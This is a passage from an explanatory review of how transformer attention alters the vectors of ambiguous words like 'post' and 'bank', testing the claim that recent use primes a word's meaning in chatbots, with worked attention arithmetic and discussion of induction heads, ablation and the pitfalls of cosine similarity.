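# How context changes a transformer's representation of an ambiguous word, and how recent use shifts its meaning

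## Ambiguous words, word vectors and the explanation to be tested

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, takes a stretch of text and estimates what comes next. Many words have more than one meaning, and a recent use of a word can affect how the model treats the same word later. "Post" can mean mail or a job. Suppose a chatbot receives the sentence "The man accepted the post in the accountancy firm" among a few dozen unrelated ones. If it is given the bare word "post" a little later and asked for one associated word, it will answer with something like "work" more often than it would have without the sentence.

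Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, ran this experiment on ChatGPT and Vicuna, a smaller open-source chatbot, as one of twelve taken from the psychology of language. Across 39 ambiguous words, the earlier sentence raised the share of ChatGPT's answers that fitted the word's meaning in that sentence from 33% to 53%. People, too, are more likely to give an ambiguous word a meaning they have recently seen or heard it used with, which psychologists call word-meaning priming. Cai and colleagues suggest that a program could come to behave this way because the earlier sentence changes the numbers that represent "post". This explanation is plausible, but their experiment tested only its last step.

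### Kinds of ambiguity

An ambiguous word has more than one meaning, and linguists classify such words by whether their meanings are related. Homonyms have unrelated meanings that share a spelling and a sound by accident, such as the bark of a dog and the bark of a tree, while polysemes have related meanings. *The Advantages and Disadvantages of Semantic Ambiguity* (Rodd, Gaskell and Marslen-Wilson, 2000) gives the example of "twist", which can mean a bend in a road, a surprise at the end of a story or a dance. Dictionaries give unrelated meanings separate entries and group related senses under one entry. People often disagree about how to classify a particular word, though, and Rodd and colleagues suggest that the two types may be ends of a continuum.

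This difference affects how fast people recognise words. Rodd and colleagues had people decide whether a string of letters, or in a second experiment a spoken sound, was an English word. People answered faster for words with many related senses and slower for words with unrelated meanings, though the slowing was clear only in the spoken test and was just a trend in the written one. One possible explanation for the delay is that the same units in a network have to represent both meanings of "bark", which interfere with each other. A language model has a similar constraint, because it starts with the same list of numbers for "bark" whichever meaning is intended.

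Most English words are ambiguous. DeLong, Trott and Kutas (2022), in *Offline dominance and zeugmatic similarity normings of variably ambiguous words*, cite an earlier count by Rodd and others in which 84% of words are polysemes and 7% are homonyms. The two groups overlap heavily. "Bridge" is a homonym (a structure, a card game), but the structure sense also covers dental work and part of the nose. Only eight of the dictionary homonyms that DeLong and colleagues examined lacked related senses like these.

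A word's meanings also differ in how often people use them. The most frequent is called the dominant meaning, and the others are subordinate meanings. For "hand", *Gaming experience affects the interpretation of ambiguous words* gives the body part as dominant and a set of playing cards as subordinate. DeLong and colleagues cite work in which the dominant meaning of a homonym often accounts for more than 75% of its uses.

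Researchers commonly measure dominance through word association. They present a word with no context, ask for the first related word that comes to mind, and sort the answers by meaning. Gilbert and Rodd (2022), in *Dominance Norms and Data for Spoken Ambiguous Words in British English*, pooled 29,542 such answers to 243 spoken words from people in the United Kingdom. For "bark", "tree" and "dog" made up about 88% of the answers. The results are specific to a population and a time. British speakers use "tap" for the water fitting that Americans would call a "faucet", and "post" has been gaining a social media meaning.

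The experiment on chatbots used the same task, and Cai and colleagues scored many of the answers with Gilbert and Rodd's database. They counted answers that fitted the subordinate meaning, which for "post" was the job. This left room to detect an increase, since a meaning that is already chosen nearly every time cannot become much more common.

### Tokens, vectors and layers

Before a language model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually stay whole, while rarer ones are split into several tokens. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a scheme that splits "Leiden" into "Lei" and "den".

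Each token then gets a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. Older programs gave each word a single arbitrary code number, which showed whether two words were identical but not whether they were similar. Smith (2020), in *Contextual Word Representations*, illustrates the problem with a sentence to complete, in which S. will eat anything, but V. hates ___. "Peas", "sprouts" and "chicken" could all fill the blank, and a program should be able to apply what it has learned about one to the others. Vectors make this possible because similar words can have similar numbers.

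Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer passes one vector per token through a stack of layers. Each layer revises the vectors, partly by mixing in information from other tokens through a mechanism called attention. RoBERTa-base, which is small by present standards, has 12 layers, a vocabulary of 50,265 tokens and 768 numbers in each vector.

At the top of the stack, a chatbot's model turns the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. This is next-token prediction. Training consists largely of adjusting the model's internal numbers so that the token that really came next in some text gets a higher probability. Multiplied together, the predictions give the probability of a whole text:

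P(w₁, …, wₖ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₖ | w₁, …, wₖ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". Every factor after the first depends on all the tokens before it, and the probability of each token in a chatbot's answer depends on the earlier tokens in the same way. A chatbot answers "post" with "work" because "work" had a fairly high probability given the whole conversation, including the mention of the accountancy firm. We should therefore expect the earlier sentence to have some influence, but we still need to explain why it favours one meaning of "post", and how.

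### From one vector per word to one vector per use

The static vector is the list of numbers a model looks up for a token before using any context. The contextual vector is the list at that token's position in a given layer, after the model has mixed in context. A word therefore has one static vector, but a contextual vector for each layer at each occurrence.

Static vectors came first. They rest on an idea from 1950s linguistics that the words around a word are a good guide to its meaning. One way to build them is to count each word's neighbours. In an illustration from *Agentic Large Language Models*, "cherry" appears near "pie" 442 times and near "computer" twice. "Strawberry" shows much the same pattern, so the two words get similar vectors. Counting produces very long vectors that are mostly zeros. Word2vec, a method from 2013, learns short ones instead. It starts from random numbers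 and adjusts them step by step so that words that occur together get similar vectors and randomly paired words get dissimilar ones.

Either way, each word gets a single vector. "Bank" has the same vector in a sentence about withdrawing money as in one about a swimmer beside a river, so that vector must either blend the two meanings or favour one.

Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) dealt with this in *Deep contextualized word representations* by computing a new vector for every occurrence of a word. Their system, ELMo, used LSTMs rather than a transformer. LSTMs are networks that process a text one word at a time and keep a memory of what they have processed. ELMo ran one set forwards through the sentence and another backwards. The paper compared ELMo with an older static method on the word "play". The static vector's nearest neighbours were words associated mainly with sport, such as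 "game", "player" and "football". With ELMo, the nearest neighbour of "play" in a sentence about baseball was another sporting use of the word, while in a sentence about Broadway it was a theatrical use.

Two well-chosen examples prove little, so Peters and colleagues also measured how well ELMo's vectors distinguish a word's senses. They averaged the vectors for each labelled sense, then assigned each new occurrence of the word to the sense with the nearest average. This method scored 69.0 out of 100, compared with 65.9 for always picking the sense that a standard dictionary database lists first, which is usually the most common one. The vectors did carry information about meaning in context, but they beat this simple baseline by only 3.1 points.

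Transformers then took over the job, using attention instead of the running memory. *Tracing the Evolution of Word Embedding Techniques in Natural Language Processing* (2026), a survey covering work since 1954, describes how word vectors changed from separate components that programmers plugged into other systems to internal states of one large model.

A transformer starts with a static vector for each token, and these vectors already carry some meaning. Grindrod and Grindrod (2025), in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, examined whether static vectors hold any meaning or whether attention supplies all of it. They sorted RoBERTa-base's static vectors into 200 clusters and read through them. Many clusters held only symbols and word fragments, but 67 clearly grouped words by meaning, including body parts, clothing and family relations. The clustering cannot show how an ambiguous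 word like "post" might hold both mail and employment, because it puts each token in exactly one group. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, describe the meanings of such a word as entangled in its static vector and separated by the transformer's layers. In their example, "lamb" starts with the same vector in "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb", and the layers have to produce a different representation in each.

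To say how different, researchers need a measure, and the usual one is cosine similarity. It tells how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the products. The bottom multiplies their lengths, each of which is the square root of the sum of the vector's squared numbers. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24 and each length is 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), the top is 12 − 12 = 0, so the similarity is 0 and the vectors are at right angles. Doubling (3, 4) to (6, 8) does not change the similarity, because the direction stays the same. Similarity ranges from 1 for vectors in the same direction to −1 for vectors in opposite directions.

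Rivière and Trott use cosine distance, the reverse of this measure, to compare the two "lambs" layer by layer. A low similarity shows that the vectors differ, but not that they differ because of meaning, since any change in the surrounding words can move a vector. Looking at the individual numbers cannot settle the cause either because, as Smith notes of learned vectors in general, no single number stands for anything a person could name.

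### The explanation in six premises

Cai and colleagues state their explanation in a couple of sentences and hedge it, saying that the human-like results "may be explained" by how the models compute. Spelled out in full, the explanation has six premises.

1. Attention lets the vector at a word's position depend on earlier parts of the conversation.
2. The same word therefore gets different vectors in different contexts.
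3. The differences track meaning, so that "post" the job and "post" the mail differ in a way that corresponds to those meanings.
4. An earlier use of the word shifts the vector of a later use. After the accountancy sentence, the vector for a bare "post" is more job-like than it would otherwise have been.
5. That shift changes the output, making "work" more probable and "letter" less.
6. The result resembles word-meaning priming in people.

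The experiment gives direct evidence only about the end of this chain. Cai and colleagues recorded which words the chatbots produced and compared the pattern with human results. For the claims about attention and context-dependent vectors, they cite earlier research, including Peters and colleagues. They inferred the rest. They used ChatGPT through its public website, which returns only text. Vicuna is open-source, so they could have recorded its vectors, but they collected only its answers.

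Cai and colleagues apply the same reasoning to "bonnet", which both chatbots took to mean a hat more often when the user claimed to be American and part of a car more often when the user claimed to be British. They also suggest that it helps explain why ChatGPT tends to miss the error in a question about Snoopy the black and white cat. Snoopy is a dog, but the surrounding words may move the vector for "cat" so far towards a meaning that fits the context that ChatGPT misses the mistake.

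The argument is weakest between premises 2 and 4. "Lamb" has different vectors after "marinated" and after "friendly", but in those cases the cue is right next to the word. Priming requires a cue to affect a later "post" dozens of unrelated sentences away, where no nearby words indicate its meaning. Attention makes this possible in principle, but one would have to measure whether it happens and how strongly.

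Premise 5 also has an alternative. The model produces its answer at a position after the bare "post", and attention at that position can draw directly on the accountancy sentence. "Work" could then become more probable while the vector for the later "post" hardly changed. Cai and colleagues included a control that rules out the simplest version of this explanation. Some runs used the sentence "The man accepted the job in the accountancy firm", which keeps the topic but drops the ambiguous word. Across the whole set, such sentences had a much smaller effect, too small to distinguish from chance. The repeated word therefore matters, but it could matter in two ways that would produce the same output: the earlier "post" might change the vector of the later one, or the later one might only help the model find the earlier sentence and take the answer from there.

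## How attention mixes earlier words into a word's vector

Only attention moves information from one position in a text to another. If the accountancy sentence makes a chatbot treat a bare "post" differently dozens of sentences later, attention must have carried information from that sentence to either the later "post" or the place where the answer begins. We can calculate attention by hand if the numbers are small enough.

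### One attention head

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) described the first transformer, which was built for translation. Chatbots still use its basic unit, the attention head, which lets one position take in information from others, weighted by relevance.

A head starts from the running vector at each position, which is the token's static vector plus everything that earlier layers have added to it. The head multiplies each running vector by each of three tables of numbers learned in training, which gives three shorter vectors called the query, the key and the value. The head uses the queries and keys to determine how much each position's value contributes.

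Take "bank" in "the river bank". The head compares the query at "bank" with the key at each position up to and including "bank" itself. The comparison is a dot product, the multiply-and-add operation from the top half of cosine similarity, and a high score marks a position as relevant. The head divides each score by √dₖ, where dₖ is the length of a key. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so that the weights are positive and add up to 1. Finally, the head multiplies each position's value by its weight and adds up the results. Vaswani and colleagues write the calculation for all positions at once as

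Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Here Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values stacked into tables, and QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key.

Dividing by √dₖ keeps longer vectors from producing more extreme scores. If the numbers in a query and a key vary independently around zero with a variance of 1, their dot product has a variance of dₖ. Without this scaling, when dₖ is large, softmax would give nearly all the weight to one position, and small changes to the scores would hardly affect the result, which makes training difficult. Keys in the original model had 64 numbers, so it divided every score by 8.

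Another learned table converts the head's output to the same length as the running vector at "bank", and the model adds the result to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Whatever a head adds to it stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it out.

Elhage and colleagues also point out that different tables control where a head gets its information and what it copies from there. A head could put most of its weight on "river" and copy only the fact that the word is singular, so a high attention weight does not show that the head has copied any of the word's meaning. The researchers often found heads that copied a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words.

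The weights in one head add up to 1, so its output is an average, which can blur different kinds of information together. Transformers therefore have many heads that run in parallel. The original transformer had eight per layer. GPT-3, the 2020 model that Grindrod (2024) uses as an example in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, has 96 heads in each of 96 layers, or 9,216 in all. Training alone determines which words each head responds to and what it copies.

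After attention, each layer has a feed-forward block. It multiplies the vector by a table, sets the negative numbers to zero and multiplies by another table. It does this at each position separately, so it cannot bring in information from other words, but it can transform what attention has brought in. Researchers understand these blocks less well than attention. Elhage and colleagues left them out of most of their analysis, which covered models with at most two layers.

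### A worked example

In this example, each vector has only two numbers, one for money and one for rivers. The static vector for "bank" is (0.6, 0.4), so the river number is 40% of the total. To keep the arithmetic short, we use each word's running vector as its value, give scores already divided by √dₖ, and ignore the feed-forward blocks.

"Bank" now appears after "river" and a filler word that has nothing to do with either meaning.

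| Position | Score | e to the score | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| filler | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (0, 0) |
| "river" | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (0, 1) |
| "bank" | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (0.6, 0.4) |

The weighted sum of the values is about (0.15, 0.76). Adding it to the (0.6, 0.4) already at "bank" gives about (0.75, 1.16). The river share has risen from 40% to 61%, so "bank" is now closer to the riverside meaning than to the money one. The head did this without reducing the money number, which grew slightly because "bank" also attended to itself.

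Suppose "bank" appears again later with no helpful words around it, and the first layer leaves it at (0.6, 0.4). In the next layer, it attends to itself and to the earlier "bank" with a score of 1 each, and to a filler with a score of 0. The weights are about 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. The earlier "bank" now contributes (0.75, 1.16), its vector after attending to "river". The later "bank" ends up near (1.17, 1.06), so its river share rises from 40% to about 48%, but its money component is still larger.

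Cai and colleagues' explanation depends on this kind of shift. If the first "bank" had followed a word with the value (1, 0), such as "deposit", the same steps would have given the later "bank" a river share of about 35%. The later "bank" has the same static vector and immediate surroundings in both cases, so the difference comes only from the earlier use.

The priming experiment put dozens of sentences between the two uses, far more than a single filler. With 100 fillers scoring 0, the earlier "bank" gets a weight of only 0.026, and the later one's river share rises to just 41%. If the head matches the two "banks" more strongly, with scores of 6 instead of 1, the share returns to 48% despite the 100 fillers, because softmax magnifies differences between scores. Distance does not appear in the basic formula, so the earlier word's weight depends on how its score compares with those of all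 the other words in the text. Vaswani and colleagues count it as an advantage that attention connects any two positions in one step.

### Why later text cannot change an earlier vector

A model would learn little from next-token prediction if it could copy the answer from later in the text. A causal mask prevents this by setting the score of every later position to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero.

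Because of the mask, a word's vector cannot reflect cues that come after it. In "The bank of the river was muddy", the vector at "bank" can draw only on "The" and "bank", so in every layer it is identical to the vector at "bank" in "The bank raised its interest rates". The model can still represent that the sentence is about a riverside, but only at "river" and the positions after it. Chatbots save time by storing the keys and values of text they have already processed and reusing them for each new token, which is safe because later text cannot change them.

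Experimenters can easily overlook that a causal mask keeps later words out of a word's vector. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) compares the vectors of ambiguous words in three models with causal masks. It pairs the sentence about the muddy riverbank with "I need to go to the bank to deposit money". The two vectors at "bank" will differ, but only because different words come before it. "River" and "deposit" come after "bank", so they can't affect its vector.

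In models without the mask, every position can draw on the whole sentence, so later words can change the vectors of earlier ones. Storer and Zimmerman (2026), in *Contextual trajectory and incremental contextual displacement*, fed sentences to one such model, RoBERTa, one word at a time and recomputed the vectors after each addition. They used garden-path sentences, which lead the reader into a wrong interpretation before a later word rules it out. The vectors moved sharply around the word that caused the difficulty. Even the first word's vector, which would stay fixed in a chatbot's model, shifted in a way that helped distinguish these sentences from ordinary ones.

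*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) studies the same kind of sentence in models with a mask. One example is "The boy fed the chicken smiled", in which somebody fed the chicken to the boy. A model with a mask may build the wrong reading at "fed" and "chicken", and it can correct that reading only at "smiled" or later.

The vector for a word's second occurrence can include information from words that followed the first. Because the mask blocks attention to later words, "She loves summer but dislikes the heat" and "She loves summer for the warm evenings" have identical vectors for their first three words. This is a problem when the vectors are meant to summarise whole sentences. In *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*, Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024) therefore gave the model each sentence twice and took the vectors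 from the second copy, where "She loves summer" can draw on the complete first copy.

To check that this worked, they took groups of sentences with the same opening and averaged the vectors of only the opening words in the second copy. These averages were typically closer for two sentences whose endings meant the same thing than for two whose endings differed, so the repeated words had picked up information from text that followed their first occurrence. This makes it more plausible that an earlier "post" could affect a later one, but the conditions here were much easier because the copies were next to each other, the whole sentence was repeated, and the prompt told the model to rewrite it.

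The mask also limits the vector for "post" in the priming sentence, "The man accepted the post in the accountancy firm". The strongest evidence for the job meaning comes after "post", so the vector there can reflect "accepted", which is a decent hint, but not "accountancy". If a later "post" got its job-like quality only from the earlier one, that quality would be based on that hint alone.

### Attention heads that connect a word to its cue

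The attention head in the worked example is invented. Rivière and Trott looked for real heads that attend from an ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning, such as from "lamb" to "marinated".

Rivière and Trott started with RAW-C, a dataset in which people rated how related a word's meanings were in two sentences, from 1 (totally unrelated) to 5 (the same meaning). Each word appears in four sentences, two for each meaning. The full set has 672 sentence pairs, but they used only the 504 with ambiguous nouns. In these pairs the cue to the meaning comes before the noun, as in "marinated lamb". With verbs it comes after, as in "broke the promise", where the mask would hide it. Of the pairs they kept, 318 involve related meanings and 186 unrelated ones.

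The models came from the Pythia family, which ranges from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For each pair, the researchers measured the cosine distance between the word's two vectors in every layer. They then calculated how much of the variation in the human ratings those distances could explain, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The best layer of the smallest model explained 0.15. A model with 410 million parameters reached 0.524, and one with 6.9 billion reached 0.598, the highest score. Agreement between the human raters gave a benchmark of 0.64. Most of the gain came by 410 million parameters, since that model did 92% as well as the 12-billion one with about 3% of the parameters.

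They next recorded how much weight each head gave to the cue when updating the noun. In the smallest model, one head in the third layer stood out, giving the cue an average weight of 0.76, a little more than "river" received in the worked example. Pythia's developers published snapshots of each model taken during training, so Rivière and Trott could follow these heads as they formed. In the smallest model, attention to the cue rose sharply between 1,000 and 2,000 training steps, at about the same time as the vectors began to match the human ratings.

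This could simply be an effect of word position, because the cue always came immediately before the noun and many models have previous-token heads, which attend to the preceding token whatever it is. Rivière and Trott tested this possibility in three ways.

- They compared each head's attention to the cue with its attention to preceding tokens in general. At the end of training, only the strongest head in the small model still favoured cues by a significant margin. In the 410-million model, 11 heads passed.
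- They separated the cue from the noun, as in "friendly sort of lamb". The small model's strongest head now attended mainly to "of", but another head in the same layer kept attending to "friendly". The larger model had several heads that did so.
- They changed the cue's part of speech, for example by using a verb, as in "He swung the bat". In the small model, almost entirely different heads responded to verbs and to nouns. A few heads in the larger model responded to both.

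The small model's best head therefore seems to usually attend to the preceding word, with some extra sensitivity to cues. The larger model has heads that respond to cues more generally.

Rivière and Trott tested whether the heads matter by ablation, which means switching off a component to see what depends on it. They set the query and key tables of the chosen heads to zero, so those heads could no longer select words by their content. For comparison, they did the same to other heads in the same layers. In the small model, ablating the chosen heads lowered the explained variation by about 0.03 more than ablating the others, a large difference when the total is 0.15. In the 410-million-parameter model, ablating six of the 384 heads made a difference of only about 0.001 on average across layers, and none in the layer that best matched human ratings. Rivière and Trott suggest that other heads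 overlap in function with the ablated ones and compensate for their loss.

These results support the explanation's first premise, that attention lets context alter a word's vector, and they identify some of the heads responsible in the small model. They tell us less about how general the mechanism is. In nine further training runs, the small model developed the ability at about the same point, but the head that attended most to the cue was in the third layer in about half the runs and in the fourth in the rest. The ablations covered only the original sentences. Rivière and Trott did not test phrases with unambiguous nouns, such as "marinated pork", so we don't know whether the heads specialise in ambiguous words. Every cue was in the same sentence as its noun, so the study does not test whether one use of a word affects a later use.

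### Three ways an earlier use can act on a later one

Suppose the word "post" appears on its own after the accountancy sentence. That sentence could make "work" a more likely answer in at least three ways.

Heads at the later "post" could also attend directly to the words around the earlier one, "accountancy" and "firm", just as "bank" attended to "river". The mask allows this because both words come before the later "post". But Cai and colleagues' control sentences, which kept such context words and left out the ambiguous word, had little effect. If heads do use this route, they apparently rely on the repeated word to locate the context words.

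**Attention to the earlier word's own vector.** In the second half of the worked example, the later "post" could attend to the earlier "post", whose vector already leans towards the job meaning because of "accepted". This needs at least two layers, one to add context to the earlier word's vector and a subsequent one to pass that context to the later word. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) describes how deeper layers draw on versions of earlier tokens that contain more and more context, which increases the influence of early text.

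Many models have an induction circuit, a set of attention heads that together predict B after A because B followed A earlier in the text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) explains how it works. First, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the vector at the next position. In the accountancy sentence, "in" follows "post", so the vector at "in" now contains the information that "post" came before it. In a later layer, an induction head at the new "post" uses that information to attend to the earlier "in", and makes "in" more probable as the next word.

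An induction circuit can do this without representing what "post" means, and it works just as well on random strings of tokens. It can therefore change the output without changing the word's sense. It still changes the vector at "post", because that is where the model computes its prediction of the next token. If the later "post" has a different vector after the accountancy sentence, its meaning may have shifted towards jobs, or the model may only be giving "in" a higher probability as the next word.

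A looser kind of copying might explain the priming result, but literal copying cannot explain it alone because "work" does not appear in the sentence. Olsson and colleagues propose that in larger models the same heads complete patterns with similar words as well as identical ones, and they give examples from translation.

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that the two kinds of copying depend largely on different heads. They studied four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters and gave them lists of words to copy, translate or replace with synonyms or antonyms. In Llama-2-7b, ablating what they call token induction heads ruined the copying of nonsense but left translation and synonyms intact. Ablating concept induction heads damaged tasks that depend on meaning but spared exact copying. With 32 token heads ablated, the model paraphrased sentences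 that it was supposed to repeat word for word. A concept head could in principle pick up the idea of employment from the accountancy sentence and promote "work" directly. However, the division was weaker for single-token words, and ablating token heads gave less clear results in one of the four models.

How much large models rely on induction is still in dispute. Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 models and ran more than 50,000 ablations. They describe their evidence that induction explains most use of context as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but mainly correlational for large models.

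Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task, such as "give the opposite". Across 12 models, learning a task from a few examples in the prompt depended mostly on the function-vector heads. Once they excluded heads that scored highly as both types, ablating induction heads in models above a billion parameters hurt this learning about as little as ablating random heads. Induction heads had a larger effect than function-vector heads on the measure Olsson and colleagues had used, which is how much easier the 500th token of a text is to predict than the 50th.

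Priming probably involves both function-vector heads and induction heads, because the chatbot has to follow an instruction to give an associated word and draw on a sentence far back in the conversation. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports that the damage from ablating induction heads grows with position in the text, while the damage from ablating function-vector heads mostly levels off. This suggests that induction heads matter more in long texts, though the study measured token prediction in general, not word meanings.

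Induction heads also depend on other heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes context-matching heads, which help induction heads select the pattern that currently applies. Ablating them hurt the models' predictions much more than ablating the same number of random heads. A similar mechanism might matter if a conversation had used "post" in both senses, because the model would have two earlier uses to draw on.

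### Telling the routes apart

We could test where the later "post" gets its sense without access to the model's internals, so the test would work even on a closed chatbot. The accountancy sentence could be reworded as "At the accountancy firm, the man accepted the post". The words are nearly the same, but the earlier "post" can now draw on "accountancy" and "firm", which come before it. If the later "post" gets its sense from the earlier one's vector, this version should prime the job meaning more strongly than the original, whereas if it draws on the surrounding words directly, the order should matter much less.

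In an open model, researchers can cut individual connections to find which ones carry the effect. They could set the attention weight from the later "post" to the earlier one to zero and leave everything else in place, then restore it and cut the links to "accountancy" and "firm" instead. If a cut removes the effect, that suggests the information came through the connections that were cut. A single cut could miss information that arrives indirectly, because the vector at "firm" may already include something from the earlier "post", and the full stop may contain a rough summary of the whole sentence.

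Activation patching, which copies an internal vector from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes, can show whether the later word's vector matters. Researchers would take the vector at the later "post" from a run with the accountancy sentence and insert it into a run without that sentence. If "work" becomes more likely, the vector carries the effect. If the answer stays the same, the model must be drawing directly on the accountancy sentence when it produces its answer. Researchers would also have to check which words become more likely, because an increase for "in" would suggest literal copying, while an increase for "work" would suggest a change of sense.

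The choice of position matters in patching. Scott and colleagues used patching on ambiguous words, with pairs such as "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". These sentences are identical up to and including "bank", so the mask makes the vectors there identical too, and swapping them would change nothing. Any effect of patching this pair has to come from a later position.

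Finally, ablating token induction heads should remove any priming that comes from literal copying, and ablating concept induction heads should remove any that comes from copying meanings. Yin and Steinhardt found that some induction heads also carry function vectors, and that some effects earlier researchers had attributed to induction came mostly from these heads. A clean test would therefore leave these heads on and compare the effect of ablating the other induction heads with that of ablating an equal number of random heads.

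## Do differences between contextual vectors track meaning?

The explanation's second premise, that the same word gets different vectors in different contexts, is true but nearly trivial. Almost any change to the preceding text changes the vector at "post", even replacing "the man" with "the woman" or adding a remark about the weather. The explanation therefore depends mainly on its third premise, that these differences track meaning.

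A fair test can compare the vectors for "bat" in three sentences: "She dropped the wooden bat", "She dropped the metal bat" and "She dropped the sleeping bat". The first two use the word in the same sense, and the third uses it in another. If vectors track meaning, then over many such sets the two same-sense vectors should usually be closer to each other than to the third. The distance between the same-sense vectors is the baseline for judging the other distances. The word's position stays the same and only the word before it changes, because differences in position and in the other words could produce the distance by themselves.

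Rivière and Trott came close to this design by using sentences that differ only in the cue, such as the two about lamb. The distances they measured followed human ratings of relatedness fairly well. Most other researchers have relaxed at least one of the conditions.

### How much a word's vectors vary

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured how much a word's vectors vary with context in ELMo and two transformers, BERT (no causal mask) and GPT-2 (causal mask). The main measure was self-similarity, the average cosine similarity between all pairs of a word's vectors in one layer. A value of 1 would mean that context makes no difference. In all three models, self-similarity was lower on average in the higher layers, and it was lowest in GPT-2.

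Raw similarities can mislead because contextual vectors lie in a narrow cone. In GPT-2, the average similarity between random words was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. If the uses of a word have an average similarity of 0.95 but random words average 0.99, the word's uses are less alike than unrelated words are. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the random-word average for each layer. After this correction, the uses of a word in GPT-2's last layer were hardly more alike than random words.

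This variation need not reflect meaning, and one result suggests that much of it doesn't. Words such as "the", "of" and "to" had some of the lowest self-similarities, although they are not ambiguous in the way "post" is. They appear in a wide variety of sentences, and Ethayarajh concluded that this variety, more than the number of meanings a word has, drives the variation in its vectors.

Ethayarajh also estimated that a single static vector could explain, on average, less than 5% of the variance in a word's contextual vectors in any layer of any model tested. Ethayarajh concluded that the models don't simply assign each use of a word one of a short list of sense vectors. That seems right, but the vectors for "post" could still form two loose clusters, one for jobs and one for mail, with much other variation inside each.

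The 5% figure probably describes how the vectors for a word's uses scatter around their average, rather than how well that average could stand in for them. The standard method for finding the direction that accounts for the most variation subtracts the average vector first, and Ethayarajh's other results suggest that the calculation did this. If a set of vectors of similar length has an average cosine similarity of 0.6, one direction must account for at least 60% of their total squared length. In most of GPT-2's layers, even random words have similarities of around 0.6 or more, yet Ethayarajh reports only about 30% for a word's uses before any correction.

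Peters and colleagues tested for sense more directly. The upper of ELMo's two layers scored 69.0, and the lower scored 67.4. The order was reversed for identifying parts of speech, such as noun or verb, where the lower layer was 97.3% accurate and the upper layer 96.8%. The vectors therefore carry information about grammar as well as sense, and a change in either can move them.

The same researchers ran the sense test on CoVe, a set of contextual vectors taken from a translation network. CoVe's two layers scored 59.4 and 64.7, both worse than always choosing a word's first dictionary sense. Vectors that depend on context can therefore identify a word's sense less accurately than a rule that ignores context.

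### When a few numbers dominate cosine similarity

Cosine similarity adds up contributions from every number in a vector, and very large numbers can outweigh the rest. Suppose each vector has three numbers, one for jobs, one for mail, and one that is large for every word. A job use of "post" might be (1, 0, 10) and a mail use (0, 1, 10). Their cosine similarity is 100/101, or 0.99, although they differ in both of the numbers that represent meaning. Suppose also that the third number depends on position and drops to 2 later in the text. A second job use there would be (1, 0, 2), and its similarity to the first job use is 0.93, lower than the similarity between the first job use and the mail use.

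Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that real models have this problem. They calculated how much each of the 768 numbers in a vector contributed to the average similarity of random words in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, another transformer. In two of XLNet's late layers, a single number contributed 99% or more. They call such numbers "rogue dimensions" and found that they also largely determine which words look similar. When they removed three numbers from the vectors in GPT-2's last layer, the new similarities explained only 23% of the variation in the old ones. In one late layer of BERT, the new similarities explained only 5% after a single number was removed. Static vectors and early layers were mostly unaffected.

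The rogue dimensions correlated strongly with a word's position in the text and with punctuation, so an experimenter who lets position vary may mainly be measuring position. Timkey and van Schijndel also set individual dimensions to zero and found that the ones that dominated cosine similarity were not the ones that changed the model's predictions most.

Ethayarajh's correction does not solve this, because subtracting the same baseline from every similarity in a layer leaves the pairs in the same order. The rogue dimensions still determine which pairs rank as most similar. Timkey and van Schijndel repeated Ethayarajh's analyses without those dimensions and found the results extremely sensitive to their removal. They propose standardising each number in the vector by subtracting its average over many tokens and dividing by its standard deviation, so that all the numbers vary on the same scale.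 Afterwards, cosine similarity agreed better with people's judgements of word similarity, and the agreement no longer collapsed in the late layers.

### Same-sense uses against different-sense uses

Ma, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Layer-wise Representations of English and Chinese Homonymy in Pre-trained Language Models*, included the comparison that the early work lacked. They had GPT-4o write ten sentences for each of the two meanings of a set of English homonyms, then ran the sentences through models from four families. They argue that low similarity between the two meanings does not by itself show good disambiguation, because a model that assigned random vectors to every use of a word would also produce low similarity.

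They worked with angles, because equal steps in cosine similarity are not equal steps in direction. Going from 1 to 0.95 means turning by 18 degrees, while going from 0.05 to 0 means turning by only 3. Their similarity is 90 minus the angle between two vectors, and their score is

D = (same-sense similarity − its baseline) − (different-sense similarity − its baseline)

Each baseline is the average similarity between random words from the same sentences. The two words come from sentences that use the ambiguous word in one sense for the same-sense figure, and in different senses for the different-sense figure. The baselines should remove part of the effect of topic, since ten sentences about insects will share vocabulary whether or not they contain "fly".

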